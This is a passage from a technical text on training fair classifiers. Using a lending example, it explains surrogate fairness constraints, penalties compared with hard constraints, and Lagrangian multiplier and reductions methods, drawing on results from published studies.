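The amount of data limits how small a gap the lender can confirm. With 600 and 200 repayers, chance alone often produces gaps of up to 6 points, so the lender couldn't show that it had kept within 2.5. It would need roughly 10,000 applicants to reduce the range of chance gaps to that size. A lender with too little data would do better to keep the tolerance that the harm justifies, state how uncertain the measurement is and collect more data on B. Setting the tolerance at 6 points because that is what it can measure would be a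 mistake, since a small sample doesn't make the refusals any less harmful.

Finally, the developer can train at several values of δ and compare how much accuracy each one loses. Suppose the lender keeps A's approvals unchanged and approves more people in B, starting with those just below the cut-off. The first has a 50% chance of repaying, and the chance falls by 0.3 percentage points with each further applicant. A floor of 0.8 on selection rates then requires 39 more approvals, of whom about 17 would repay and 22 would default, for a net 5 extra mistakes among 1,500 applicants. A floor of 0.9 adds 13 mistakes in total, and exact parity adds 27. The first few approvals add few net mistakes because those applicants are almost as likely to repay as to default, but later applicants are increasingly likely to default.

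On these figures, the lender could reasonably stop at 0.8 or 0.85, or go on to 0.9 if it thinks past refusals explain much of B's lower base rate. The curve has no bend at 0.8 that would make it the natural stopping point.

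## Training with surrogate constraints

Once δ is set, the lender ideally chooses the model settings with the lowest loss in predicting repayment among those whose rates on the training sample satisfy the condition. Because these rates change in jumps as the settings vary, developers train with a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no decision, called a surrogate. If the surrogate is poor, the classifier can satisfy the surrogate constraint and still approve one group three times as often as the other.

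### The training problem

A model with adjustable weights w gives each applicant a score. Let tᵢ(w) be applicant i's score minus the cut-off, so the classifier approves anyone whose tᵢ is above zero. The selection rate of A in the training sample is

s_A(w) = (1/N_A) × Σ 1[tᵢ(w) > 0], summed over the applicants in A

where N_A is the number of applicants in A, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Training with a ratio floor means solving

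minimise (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ(w), subject to δ·s_A(w) ≤ s_B(w) and δ·s_B(w) ≤ s_A(w)

Here ℓᵢ is the prediction loss on applicant i. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. For equal opportunity, the sums in the constraints include only the repayers in each group, so the selection rates become TPRs.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train such models, calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The constraints don't provide a useful gradient for this procedure. If a small change in w moves an applicant from 0.30 to 0.29 below the cut-off, the lender still refuses her and B's selection rate stays the same, so the slope is zero. When an applicant crosses the cut-off, the rate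 jumps by 1/500 and has no slope at that point. A lender with a ratio of 0.66 therefore can't tell from the gradient which weights to change.

The jumps also make the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the loss has a single valley, and a straight line between any two permitted settings of w stays within the permitted set. A setting that no small change can improve is therefore the best one overall. Logistic regression without a fairness constraint is convex, but Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fairness Constraints* that requiring a minimum ratio of selection rates makes it non-convex.

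A surrogate replaces 1[t > 0] with a function g(t) that has a usable slope. The surrogate selection rate is the average of g(tᵢ) over the group.

### A limit or a price

A developer can impose the condition as a hard constraint in training, which rules out every classifier that violates it, however accurate. Alternatively, the developer can add a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the violation. The developer chooses λ, which determines how much weight training gives to reducing the violation relative to improving accuracy.

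In the earlier example comparing values of δ, the first extra applicant approved in B has a 50% chance of repaying, and the chance falls by 0.3 percentage points with each further approval. If the penalty counts each percentage point of the gap as 1.15 mistakes, the lender does best to approve 39 more people, which brings the ratio to 0.8. If the chance fell by 0.6 points per approval, the lender would do best to stop after 20 under the same penalty, at a ratio of 0.73. A hard constraint requiring a ratio of 0.8 would lead to 39 extra approvals in both cases, regardless of the loss in accuracy.

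In a convex problem, every hard limit has a corresponding λ that leads to the same classifier, but the developer doesn't know its value in advance. Multiplier methods adjust λ during training. In *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) instead raise λ step by step over several training runs. They count the actual approvals after each run and stop when the true gap is small enough. An inaccurate surrogate does less harm this way because the decision to stop is based on the real rates.

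### Covariance constraints

Zafar and colleagues' surrogate is the score itself. They limit the covariance between group membership and the score:

−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)·tᵢ ≤ c

where zᵢ is 1 for applicants in A and 0 for applicants in B, z̄ is A's share of all applicants, and c is the tolerance. The covariance is proportional to the difference between the groups' average scores:

covariance = (N_A·N_B / N²) × (average score in A − average score in B)

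For the lender, the factor is 1,000 × 500 / 1,500², or about 0.22, so the constraint limits the gap between the two averages.

In a linear classifier, each score is a sum of the applicant's features, weighted by w. The covariance is therefore linear in w, and the constraint becomes two linear inequalities. Adding them to logistic regression, or to a support vector machine (which also fits a boundary between the two labels), keeps the training problem convex. The trained classifier doesn't need group membership to make predictions.

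The method worked well on simple data. Zafar and colleagues generated 4,000 artificial examples. Ordinary logistic regression was 87% accurate on them, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.45. Lowering c raised the ratio to 0.70 and then 0.98, while accuracy fell to 82% and 74%. On a second set, where group and true label were more closely related, the ratio rose from 0.24 to 0.99 and accuracy fell from 87% to 60%.

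Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in an extended version of *Fairness Constraints*, also used the Adult data, where the task is to predict which of 45,222 people earn more than $50,000. They report that unconstrained logistic regression selected 8% of women and 26% of men, a ratio of 0.31. Under tighter constraints, the classifier selected more women and fewer men, which narrowed the gap but modestly reduced accuracy.

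In a set of 41,188 bank customers, the constrained classifiers equalised approval rates only by rejecting people from the better-treated group. To prevent this, the 2017 paper offers a reversed problem that minimises the covariance subject to a limit on prediction loss. A developer can set that limit for each person, so that everyone the original classifier approved stays approved. The reversed version kept those approvals and added others in both groups, but was less accurate at the same ratio of approval rates between the groups.

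A given tolerance c doesn't correspond to a fixed value of δ. Zafar and colleagues found that smaller values of c went with higher ratios, but they call this relation "only empirically observed". Zero covariance doesn't imply equal selection rates, as they note in a footnote to their 2019 paper. Contrary to what they state in both papers, equal rates don't imply near-zero covariance either, even in a large sample. For example, if half of A scores +3 and half −1, while half of B scores +1 and half −1, the classifier approves 50% of each group, but the average scores are 1 and 0. A tight covariance constraint would exclude this classifier even though it satisfies demographic parity.

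### Constraints for equal opportunity

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* adapts the covariance to error rates. For false negatives, it replaces the score with min(0, tᵢ) for repayers and with zero for defaulters, so only repayers below the cut-off contribute, each in proportion to their distance from it. The covariance is then no longer linear in the weights, and its terms for A and B curve in opposite directions, so the problem isn't convex. The solver replaces the part that curves the wrong way with a straight line, solves the resulting convex problem, redraws the line at the new solution and repeats. This usually finds a good classifier but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

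The original formula compares the average shortfall per applicant, but equal opportunity concerns the shortfall per repayer. This matters when base rates differ. With the lender's base rates of 60% in A and 40% in B, a covariance of zero would leave the average shortfall per repayer 1.5 times as large in B as in A. Zafar and colleagues corrected this in 2019 by averaging only over people with the relevant true label. The corrected formula still treats ten repayers who each miss the cut-off by 0.1 the same as one who misses it by 1.

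Their tests on artificial data show how this imprecision can affect results. In one, a constraint on false positive rates with c = 0 narrowed the rates from 25% and 4% to 15% and 10%, so zero covariance still left a gap of 5 points. In another, a constraint on false negative rates brought them from 26% and 13% to 13% and 12%, close to equal opportunity. But the first group's false positive rate rose from 30% to 69%, and accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. A lender with this classifier would approve more than two-thirds of that group's defaulters. Constraining both error rates avoided the imbalance but reduced accuracy to 58%.

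Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization under Fairness Constraints*, kept the equal opportunity constraint linear by comparing average scores among repayers alone:

−ε ≤ (average score of A's repayers) − (average score of B's repayers) ≤ ε

For a linear classifier, the difference equals w·u, where u is the average feature vector of A's repayers minus that of B's repayers. With ε = 0, the constraint becomes w·u = 0, and training remains convex. The restriction can have odd effects when there are few features. Suppose the lender uses only income and years in the current job, and A's repayers average $10,000 more income and two more years than B's. A classifier that gives income a positive weight must then give job tenure a negative one, so that each additional year lowers the score by as much as $5,000 of income raises it.

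### How a linear surrogate fails

Four applicants in group A have scores of +1, +1, +1 and −3, and four in group B have −1, −1, −1 and +3. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero and the classifier satisfies the tightest possible constraint. Yet it approves applicants with positive scores, which means 75% of A and 25% of B. If all eight would repay, the same scores also satisfy Donini and colleagues' constraint, even though the true positive rates differ by 50 percentage points.

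The surrogate also takes no account of where the cut-off is. Adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves the difference between the averages unchanged, but it can reverse which group the classifier favours:

| Added to every score | Approved in A | Approved in B | Difference in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove that this holds for both linear constraints and show how much it matters on real data. One of their six data sets was CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They used 38 descriptive labels, such as "Eyeglasses", to predict whether each person was smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They set the permitted surrogate gap to zero, trained on 10,000 people and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives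 their average test results for linear classifiers.

| Criterion | Training method | True gap in rates | Gap in average scores | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | No constraint | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Demographic parity | Zafar and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Demographic parity | SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Equal opportunity | No constraint | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
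| Equal opportunity | Donini and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Equal opportunity | SearchFair | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The linear constraints almost eliminated the difference in average scores between the groups but left most of the difference in treatment. SearchFair, the method that Lohaus and colleagues propose, nearly eliminated the difference in treatment even though the average scores stayed far apart. So on this data, the difference in average scores was a poor measure of the difference in treatment.

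Linear constraints did better on Adult and on Dutch census data, where they produced reasonably fair linear classifiers. But they failed on the same data when Lohaus and colleagues switched to a more flexible model, which can bend its boundary around individual examples. Such a model can meet the constraint by giving a few people extreme scores, which moves the average a long way but changes hardly any decisions. When they trained flexible models on 1,000 examples from Adult with few limits on their complexity, changing the fairness tolerance had no effect on the true gap.

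Donini and colleagues guarantee that the true gap is at most the surrogate gap plus a correction. The correction measures how far each group's average score is from the average of its decisions, with approval coded as +1 and refusal as −1. In the example with eight applicants, the average decisions are +0.5 and −0.5 and both average scores are zero, so the correction is 0.5, the entire true gap. Lohaus and colleagues object that a developer can calculate the correction only after training, when counting approvals is just as easy. The objection is fair, and the guarantee therefore has little practical use.

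Bounding the true gap from both sides also gives a guarantee. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) place one smooth function above the step function and another below it, and constrain both. On Lohaus and colleagues' artificial data set, no classifier satisfied both constraints when the guaranteed limit on the gap was 1.13 or lower. A gap in rates can't exceed 1, so any classifier would meet the limits that the method could satisfy on this data set.

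### Letting the true gap steer the search

SearchFair uses the convex surrogate but doesn't rely on its value to measure unfairness. It adds λ times a signed surrogate to the loss, which pushes the classifier away from the favoured group. With λ = 0, the loss has no fairness term and one group does better. With a large enough λ, the other group usually does better. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the true gap changes continuously between these two settings, under technical conditions that ordinary linear classifiers generally meet. Some value of λ in between must therefore give a gap of zero.

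The method finds that value by repeatedly halving the range of λ. Each round trains a classifier with λ at the midpoint, measures the true gap in its decisions, and keeps the half in which the gap changes sign. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. A lender that permits a gap of 5 points could use the same search and stop sooner, since a gap that moves continuously from 19 points to below zero passes through 5.

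Across the six data sets, only a non-convex method from Cotter and colleagues matched SearchFair on fairness. On Adult, every method that reached demographic parity did so with a classifier that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

Bendekgey and Sudderth identify two limits to the approach. The continuity proof requires a convex loss, which deep neural networks don't have. For some surrogates, no value of λ reverses the gap, so the search has no endpoint to start from.

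### What unbounded surrogates do to a penalty

The second limit is more general and affects any surrogate that can grow without bound. When the penalty is λ times the surrogate gap, training can lower the total loss by making that gap more and more negative, and a single extreme applicant can be enough to cause this. Bendekgey and Sudderth constructed an artificial data set on which ordinary logistic regression had 89% accuracy and a 33-point gap in selection rates. A linear penalty reduced the gap to 3 points and accuracy to 74%. They then added one person from the disadvantaged group, with feature values about a hundred times larger than anyone else's. The unconstrained classifier already classified this person correctly and didn't change. The penalised classifier's accuracy fell to 53%, because small changes to the weights on those huge values could lower the penalty by more than better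 predictions could lower the prediction loss.

Bendekgey and Sudderth prove that, under mild conditions, there is a critical λ above which changing a single weight can reduce the objective without limit. On Adult, a feature for working in protective services sets this critical value at about 0.066. Only 4% of people in the data have such jobs, so the problem barely affects accuracy, although the model's probabilities for those people become absurd. Neural networks are more vulnerable because they construct their own features. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained one on the CelebA photographs, the linear penalty broke down almost immediately, and the average log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the model gives to the true labels, was 1,000 times worse than with other surrogates.

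One remedy is to use a surrogate that is never smaller than the true gap. The gap in selection rates equals A's approval rate plus B's refusal rate, minus 1. Bendekgey and Sudderth replace the 0-or-1 indicator of approval in A with log₂(1 + eᵗ), where t is the classifier's score, and the indicator of refusal in B with log₂(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Each function is always at least as large as the indicator it replaces, so if the surrogate gap is at most ε, the true gap in A's favour is too. However, the bound is very loose. If half of each group scores +3 and half −3, the true gap is zero but the surrogate gap is about 3.5. The constraint therefore penalizes confident scores heavily, which is probably why this surrogate gave poorer likelihoods in their experiments.

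They also tried a version that amounts to reweighting the training examples by group and true label. It has weaker guarantees but performed very well. The weaker guarantees may not matter much to a developer who measures the true gap after each run anyway.

### Bounded surrogates

A surrogate that stays between 0 and 1, as a decision does, avoids the runaway penalty. The usual choice is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the cut-off. For the eight applicants above, the average of σ(t) is 0.56 in A and 0.44 in B. The surrogate gap is therefore 12 points, which is far below the true gap of 50 points but closer to it than the covariance, which is zero. Multiplying every score by 10 before applying the sigmoid makes the curve steeper and raises the surrogate gap to 49.99 points.

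Yao, Zhou and colleagues (*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, 2023) call the difference between the surrogate and the true measure the "surrogate-fairness gap". They study the role of people whose scores are far from the cut-off and propose a more general sigmoid. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, 2025) build on this work with a different curve and hard constraints.

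Their curve starts as a ramp that is 0 up to t = −0.5, rises in a straight line and is 1 from t = 0.5 onwards. The ramp has two corners, where the slope changes abruptly. To round them off, Khatti and colleagues replace the function max(u, 0) with

m(u) = ½ × (u + √(u² + μ))

where μ is a small positive number. The smoothed step is then

φ(t) = 1 − m(1 − m(t + ½))

Khatti and colleagues multiply t by a factor α to make the rise steeper, as with the sigmoid. With α = 50 the ramp is 0.02 wide, so the surrogate treats almost everyone as either approved or refused. Nearly all of the slope needed for training comes from the people on the ramp, so a very steep curve could leave too few of them. However, they report that larger factors gave better results and didn't make training harder.

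A theorem adapted from Yao and colleagues limits how far the true gap in selection rates can exceed the surrogate gap. If the surrogate gap is at most ε and every applicant's φ is within γ of 0 or 1, where γ is below one half, then the true gap in the training sample is at most ε + γ. For example, if the surrogate gap is 2 percentage points and γ = 0.01, the true gap is at most 3 percentage points.

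The bound is slightly too small, because of a slip in the proof. Take γ = 0.1 and two groups of nine. In the first, five people are approved with φ = 0.9 and four refused with φ = 0. In the second, four are approved with φ = 1 and five refused with φ = 0.1. Both averages are 0.5, so ε is zero, but the approval rates of 5/9 and 4/9 differ by 0.111, which is more than 0.1. The correct bound is

true gap ≤ (ε + γ) / (1 − γ)

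and the example reaches it exactly. For small γ the difference is negligible.

The requirement that φ be close to 0 or 1 for everyone is more of a problem. With a continuous score, somebody usually lands on the ramp, and a single applicant with φ = 0.4 raises γ to 0.4. But a few such applicants have little effect on the bound, because φ differs from the actual decision by at most about 0.5. If they make up 2% of each group, they add only about 2 percentage points.

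For a ratio floor, the same reasoning gives

true ratio ≥ δ − γ / ((1 − γ) × higher selection rate)

With δ = 0.8, γ = 0.01 and the lender's higher selection rate of 0.56, the true ratio is at least 0.78. If the lender approved only 5% of the better-treated group, the guaranteed minimum would drop to 0.60. A lender with a low approval rate therefore needs a steeper surrogate. For equal opportunity, the lender averages φ over repayers only and uses the higher TPR in the formula. If that TPR is 0.80, the ratio is at least 0.79.

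### Training at a chosen ratio floor

Khatti and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and on Law, a data set of 20,798 law students, with race. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on Adult and a linear model on Law, using 80% of each data set. They optimised with sequential quadratic programming, which handles constraints directly. Each step approximates the loss with a quadratic function and the constraints with linear ones, then moves towards the solution of this simpler problem. The experiments compared the smoothed step with the sigmoid and the covariance at a range of tolerances.

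Without a steepening factor, the smoothed step came close to the requested δ, but the sigmoid missed it by a wide margin. The sigmoid probably missed because the models' outputs lie between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, t stays between −0.5 and 0.5, where the sigmoid only ranges from 0.38 to 0.62. Even a classifier that approved all of one group and none of the other would have a surrogate ratio of at least 0.61, so requiring a ratio of at least 0.6 would have no effect.

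With α = 50, both curves produced ratios that closely matched the requested δ. Most of the improvement therefore came from steepening the curve, which a developer who already uses a sigmoid can do by changing only α. The covariance constraint could also raise the ratio, but the developer had to find the right covariance limit for each δ by trial and error.

| | Adult | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of base rates in the training data | 0.36 | 0.78 |
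| Accuracy with δ = 0.8 | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy with δ = 0.9 | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy of the best single answer for everyone | 75.6% | 89.1% |

These results are on the training data, and Khatti and colleagues report similar ones on test data. They conclude that the constraints needn't compromise accuracy. The Law results are weak evidence for this, because approving everyone satisfies any δ and is already 89.1% accurate, so a constraint could hardly lower accuracy by more than a point or two. Adult is a harder test, since a floor of 0.8 is more than twice the ratio of its base rates. There, the floor lowered accuracy by about three points compared with a model trained under a different constraint, which reached 84.6%. This is a real loss, but the classifier is still clearly better than refusing everyone.

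They also compared hard constraints with a penalty on the squared surrogate gap. On Law, a heavier penalty didn't always reduce the disparity, and on both data sets the weight's effect on disparity was too irregular to predict. With constraints, the ratio rose steadily with δ, so a developer could choose δ to get the desired ratio. Part of this contrast arises because the penalty targeted a difference and the constraints targeted a ratio, but constraints are still clearly more practical for anyone who has to meet a particular δ.

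The additional computing time was considerable on the larger model, although Khatti and colleagues call it slight. An average run on Adult took 380 minutes on a laptop with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance. On Law, all three took about 11 minutes. The steep sigmoid controlled the ratio about as well as the smoothed step, so it looks like the better first choice for a neural network.

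Hard constraints can also produce a useless classifier. When Khatti and colleagues added a second constraint, which they call "equal impact" but don't define, accuracy on Adult fell to 75.7% with δ = 0.8. A classifier that refuses everyone scores 75.6% and satisfies the disparate impact constraint at any δ. A developer should therefore check the selection rates as well as their ratio.

Large models usually train on small random batches of the data. A batch of 30 of the lender's applicants contains four of B's repayers on average, and sometimes none, so B's TPR within the batch is erratic or undefined. Khatti and colleagues fix the number of people from each group in every batch and prove that the surrogate gap's slope, calculated from a batch, is then right on average. Bendekgey and Sudderth instead write the penalty as a sum over individuals, weighting each person by their group's share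 of the full data set. Their version also works when some people's group is unknown, since the model still learns to predict from those people but the fairness penalty excludes them.

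## Training with multipliers

Multiplier methods find the weight λ of a fairness penalty during training. They raise λ while the classifier violates the constraint and lower it when the classifier satisfies the constraint by a margin, so the developer only has to choose δ. This is difficult because each change in λ changes the classifier, which changes the violation used to update λ next.

### The Lagrangian

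A ratio floor consists of two inequalities, δ·s_A − s_B ≤ 0 and δ·s_B − s_A ≤ 0. The Lagrangian adds the left side of each to the error rate, with a separate multiplier for each:

L = error rate + λ₁(δ·s_A − s_B) + λ₂(δ·s_B − s_A)

Training alternates between two steps. It first changes the model to lower L while the multipliers stay fixed. It then updates each multiplier according to how far the new classifier violates the corresponding inequality:

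λ ← max(0, λ + η × violation)

Here η is the step size, and a negative violation means the classifier meets the inequality with room to spare.

Game theorists describe this as a contest in which one player chooses the classifier to minimize L and the other chooses the multipliers to maximize it. If the classifier violates an inequality, the second player can increase L without limit by raising its multiplier, so the first player can keep L low only by satisfying both inequalities. At an equilibrium, the classifier has the lowest error rate of any that satisfies the constraint, and an inequality that holds strictly has a multiplier of zero.

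### One step for the lender

With δ = 0.8, the lender violates the first inequality by 0.8 × 0.56 − 0.37 = 0.078. For the second, 0.8 × 0.37 − 0.56 = −0.264, so the lender meets it easily. If both multipliers start at zero and η = 1, the first update sets λ₁ to 0.078 and leaves λ₂ at zero.

This changes the penalty for each decision. An approval in A raises 0.8·s_A by 0.0008, an approval in B raises s_B by 0.002, and a mistake raises the error rate by 1/1,500. If a mistake has a penalty of 1, each approval in A now adds 0.078 × 0.0008 × 1,500 = 0.094 to the total penalty, and each approval in B reduces it by 0.078 × 0.002 × 1,500 = 0.234.

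| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.094 | 1 | 0.906 |
| A, would default | 1.094 | 0 | 1.094 |
| B, would repay | −0.234 | 1 | 1.234 |
| B, would default | 0.766 | 0 | 0.766 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. Any training program that accepts weighted examples can therefore carry out the next step, even if it has no built-in support for the constraint. If λ₁ rose above 1/3, approving one of B's defaulters would cost less than refusing them, and the method would relabel B's defaulters as repayers for that round.

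Under the new costs, a classifier that uses group membership should approve applicants whose chance of repaying is above 54.7% in A and 38.3% in B, instead of 50% in both groups. A classifier without that input can only approximate these cut-offs by changing the weights on features correlated with the group.

Suppose again that the chance of repaying falls by 0.3 percentage points with each applicant below B's cut-off, and that in A, which is twice as large, it rises by 0.15 points with each applicant above the cut-off. The retrained classifier then approves 39 more people in B and refuses 31 more in A, so the selection rates become 0.448 in B and 0.529 in A. The floor requires only 0.423 in B, so the violation is now −0.025 and λ₁ falls to 0.053. Later updates give 0.061 and 0.058, and λ₁ settles at about 0.059.

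At that point the ratio is 0.8, and the lender approves 30 more people in B and refuses 24 in A. This adds between three and four expected mistakes, compared with about five if the lender had left A's approvals alone.

For equal opportunity, the extra costs apply only to repayers. The lender already meets a floor of 0.8 on the TPR ratio, so both multipliers would stay at zero. With a floor of 0.9, the violation is 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.02. One update with η = 1 then adds 0.045 to the cost of approving a repayer in A and subtracts 0.15 from that cost in B, while the costs for defaulters don't change.

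A ratio floor on selection rates also favours approving more people overall. If the lender approved every applicant, the extra costs would come to 1,200λ₁ in A and the credits to 1,500λ₁ in B, leaving a net credit of 300λ₁. If the constraint instead limits the difference between the rates, the costs and credits cancel exactly. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter and colleagues warn about the same effect with false positive rates. If each group's rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the constraint by raising the overall rate. In their experience, differences are more likely than ratios to give reasonable classifiers. Yeh and colleagues recommended ratios because they reveal disparities in rare errors. A developer who uses a ratio should check during training that the overall approval rate isn't drifting upwards.

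### The reductions method

Alekh Agarwal and colleagues built a general algorithm from this kind of step in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. It reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary weighted problems. Their constraints limit how far each group's rate may be from the overall rate, and each constraint k has a running total θₖ that starts at zero. Each round works as follows:

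1. Set the multipliers to λₖ = B·exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)), where the sum covers all constraints and B caps the total of the multipliers.
2. Turn the multipliers into costs and weights, as in the table above, and retrain an ordinary classifier on the whole data set.
3. Measure how far the new classifier violates each constraint, multiply by the step size and add the result to θₖ.
4. Average the classifiers and the multipliers from all rounds so far. Stop if changing either average alone could improve its side of the contest by no more than a preset amount ν.

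The result is a randomised classifier, which draws one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant. To see why this helps, suppose retraining can produce only two classifiers. The current one makes 305 mistakes and violates the floor by 0.078. The other approves 50% of A and 47% of B, makes 320 mistakes and meets the floor with 0.07 to spare. Retraining returns the first when λ₁ is below 0.068 and the second when it is above, so the multiplier keeps crossing that value. Drawing the second classifier for 53% of applicants gives an expected ratio of exactly 0.8 and 313 expected mistakes, seven fewer than using the second for everyone.

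Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained classifier's error rate on new applicants exceeds that of the best randomised classifier meeting the constraints by at most 2ν plus a sampling error. The trained classifier may violate each constraint by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus a sampling error that depends mainly on the size of the group. Both sampling errors typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people.

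For demographic parity with two groups, the method is guaranteed to finish within 16B² ln(5)/ν² rounds, each of which retrains the classifier. With ν = 0.01 and B = 102, which keeps the optimisation part of the violation to one percentage point, that is about 2.7 billion retrainings. This is a worst case, and the stopping test can end training far sooner. The proof also assumes that each retraining finds the lowest-cost classifier, which is itself a hard problem. The experiments used standard logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which don't guarantee this.

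The experiments tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, law school and Dutch census data, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. Almost every approach compared could greatly reduce disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where errors rose the most in relative terms. Reweighting the data only once often left a substantial disparity, so the repeated updates are worth the extra computation.

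A lender that doesn't want to randomise can use a grid search instead. With two groups and a permitted gap, the adjustments to A and B are tied together. For the example lender, a penalty of c per approval in A always comes with a reward of 2c per approval in B. The lender can try a range of values for c, train one classifier for each and pick the best compromise. On test data, this did about as well as the randomised method. But with four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which the researchers considered too computationally demanding.

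### Fairlearn's two settings

Microsoft's Fairlearn library includes both algorithms. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, the base learner needs only the usual fitting and prediction functions. The developer sets the tolerance as either a maximum gap (a difference bound) or a minimum ratio (a ratio bound).

Both bounds compare each group with the overall rate, as the constraints in the reductions method do. For the lender, a difference bound of 0.05 would therefore allow a gap of 7.5 points between A and B, and a ratio bound of 0.8 would allow a disparate impact ratio of 0.73. The lender would need a difference bound of about 0.033 to hold the gap to 5 points, and a ratio bound of 0.857 to keep the disparate impact ratio at 0.8 or higher. These conversions depend on the group sizes, so the lender should still calculate the ratio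 from the final counts.

### True rates for the multipliers

Retraining a large neural network from scratch every round is too slow, so developers update the multipliers during gradient descent, which brings back the need for surrogates. Cotter and colleagues noticed that the model's update needs a slope, but the multiplier's update needs only the size of the violation, which a program can calculate from actual decisions. Their proxy-Lagrangian method therefore trains the model on surrogates and updates the multipliers using the true rates.

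In the earlier example with eight applicants, the covariance was zero although the approval rates differed by 50 points. A multiplier updated using the covariance would stay at zero, while one updated using the true rates would rise. If a surrogate overstates the gap, the multiplier keeps rising after the classifier has met the real constraint.

In the version with a guarantee, the prediction loss has its own weight, and this weight and the multipliers always sum to 1. When the classifier violates a constraint, weight moves from the loss to that constraint. The final classifier draws at random from the models of all rounds, with probabilities proportional to the weight on the loss, so it rarely uses models from rounds with large violations. On average, it nearly satisfies the true constraints. Its loss is nearly as low as that of the best classifier that satisfies the surrogate constraints,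 though a classifier that only has to satisfy the true constraints might have a lower loss. For neural networks, the proof assumes a routine that can find nearly the best model in each round, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do.

Thousands of rounds would leave the lender with thousands of models to store. Cotter and colleagues prove that the lender never needs more than one model plus one for each constraint that holds with equality. They find this smaller mixture by solving a linear programme over the trained models. At a floor of 0.8, the lender's two inequalities can't both hold with equality unless it refuses everyone, so two models are enough.

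The experiments included a linear model on Adult and a small neural network on COMPAS, each with four equal opportunity constraints. The table gives results on test data, with the largest violation in percentage points. A negative number means the classifier met every constraint by some margin.

| Training method | Adult, error | Adult, violation | COMPAS, error | COMPAS, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
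| No constraint | 14.3% | 5.6 | 31.1% | 10.8 |
| Surrogates for both updates, best single model | 14.5% | −3.2 | 32.2% | 8.0 |
| True rates, method with a guarantee, small mixture | 14.3% | 5.6 | 31.7% | 1.1 |
| True rates, simpler update, best single model | 14.3% | −0.2 | 31.0% | −0.9 |

Using surrogates for both updates made the Adult classifier stricter than necessary and hardly helped on COMPAS. The method with the guarantee did well on COMPAS but had no effect on Adult's test violation. The best results came from a simpler multiplier update without a guarantee, and from a single model instead of a mixture. To select that model, every round's model was ranked by loss and by violation on the training data, and the one whose worse rank was best was chosen. The COMPAS test set has only 1,225 people, so small differences there mean little. Still, updating multipliers on true rates is easy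 for anyone training a network to copy.

### Ratio floors through fixed bounds

In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis and colleagues replace a ratio floor, δ, with fixed limits on every group's rate. If all the rates lie between a and a/δ, the ratio of the lowest to the highest is at least δ. Conversely, any classifier that meets the floor has rates within such a range, with a equal to its lowest rate. A developer can therefore use multipliers to solve a series of problems with different values of a, and keep the most accurate classifier. With δ = 0.8, the ranges might be 40% to 50%, then 44% to 55%, and so on.

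For selection rates and TPRs, the lender can skip this search, because multiplying out the ratio already gives two linear inequalities. The search is useful for measures such as the share of approved applicants who default, which is 14% in A and 24% in B. Both the number of approved defaulters and the number of approvals change with the classifier, so comparing the groups' shares gives a constraint that isn't linear. A fixed limit of 20% gives a linear constraint for each group: approved defaulters − 0.2 × approvals ≤ 0. Celis and colleagues say their framework is the first with provable guarantees for such measures, which the reductions method doesn't cover.

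The reported results show near-perfect fairness on several measures across the Adult, German credit and COMPAS datasets, often with little loss of accuracy. The theory assumes that the developer knows the relevant probabilities. In practice the developer has to estimate them with a fitted model, so poor estimates for a small group would affect both the constraint and the result.

### Imposing equality directly

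Barthakur and Chamon train with exact equality instead of a tolerance. The update becomes

μ ← μ + η × (group's rate − overall rate)

and μ can be negative, because the group's rate may need to move in either direction. At the end of training, the multiplier is also informative. It approximates how much the loss would change if the developer moved the target slightly. The same holds for inequalities. The lender's final λ₁ of 0.059 means that allowing a violation of 0.01 would save about 0.059 × 0.01 × 1,500 = 0.9 mistakes.

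Their main theorem compares two numbers. One is the lowest loss that the model can achieve in the population under the constraints, and the other is the optimal value of the Lagrangian on the training sample. With high probability, the difference is at most

(1 + M)·L·ν + L·K·R + (1 + M′)·ζ

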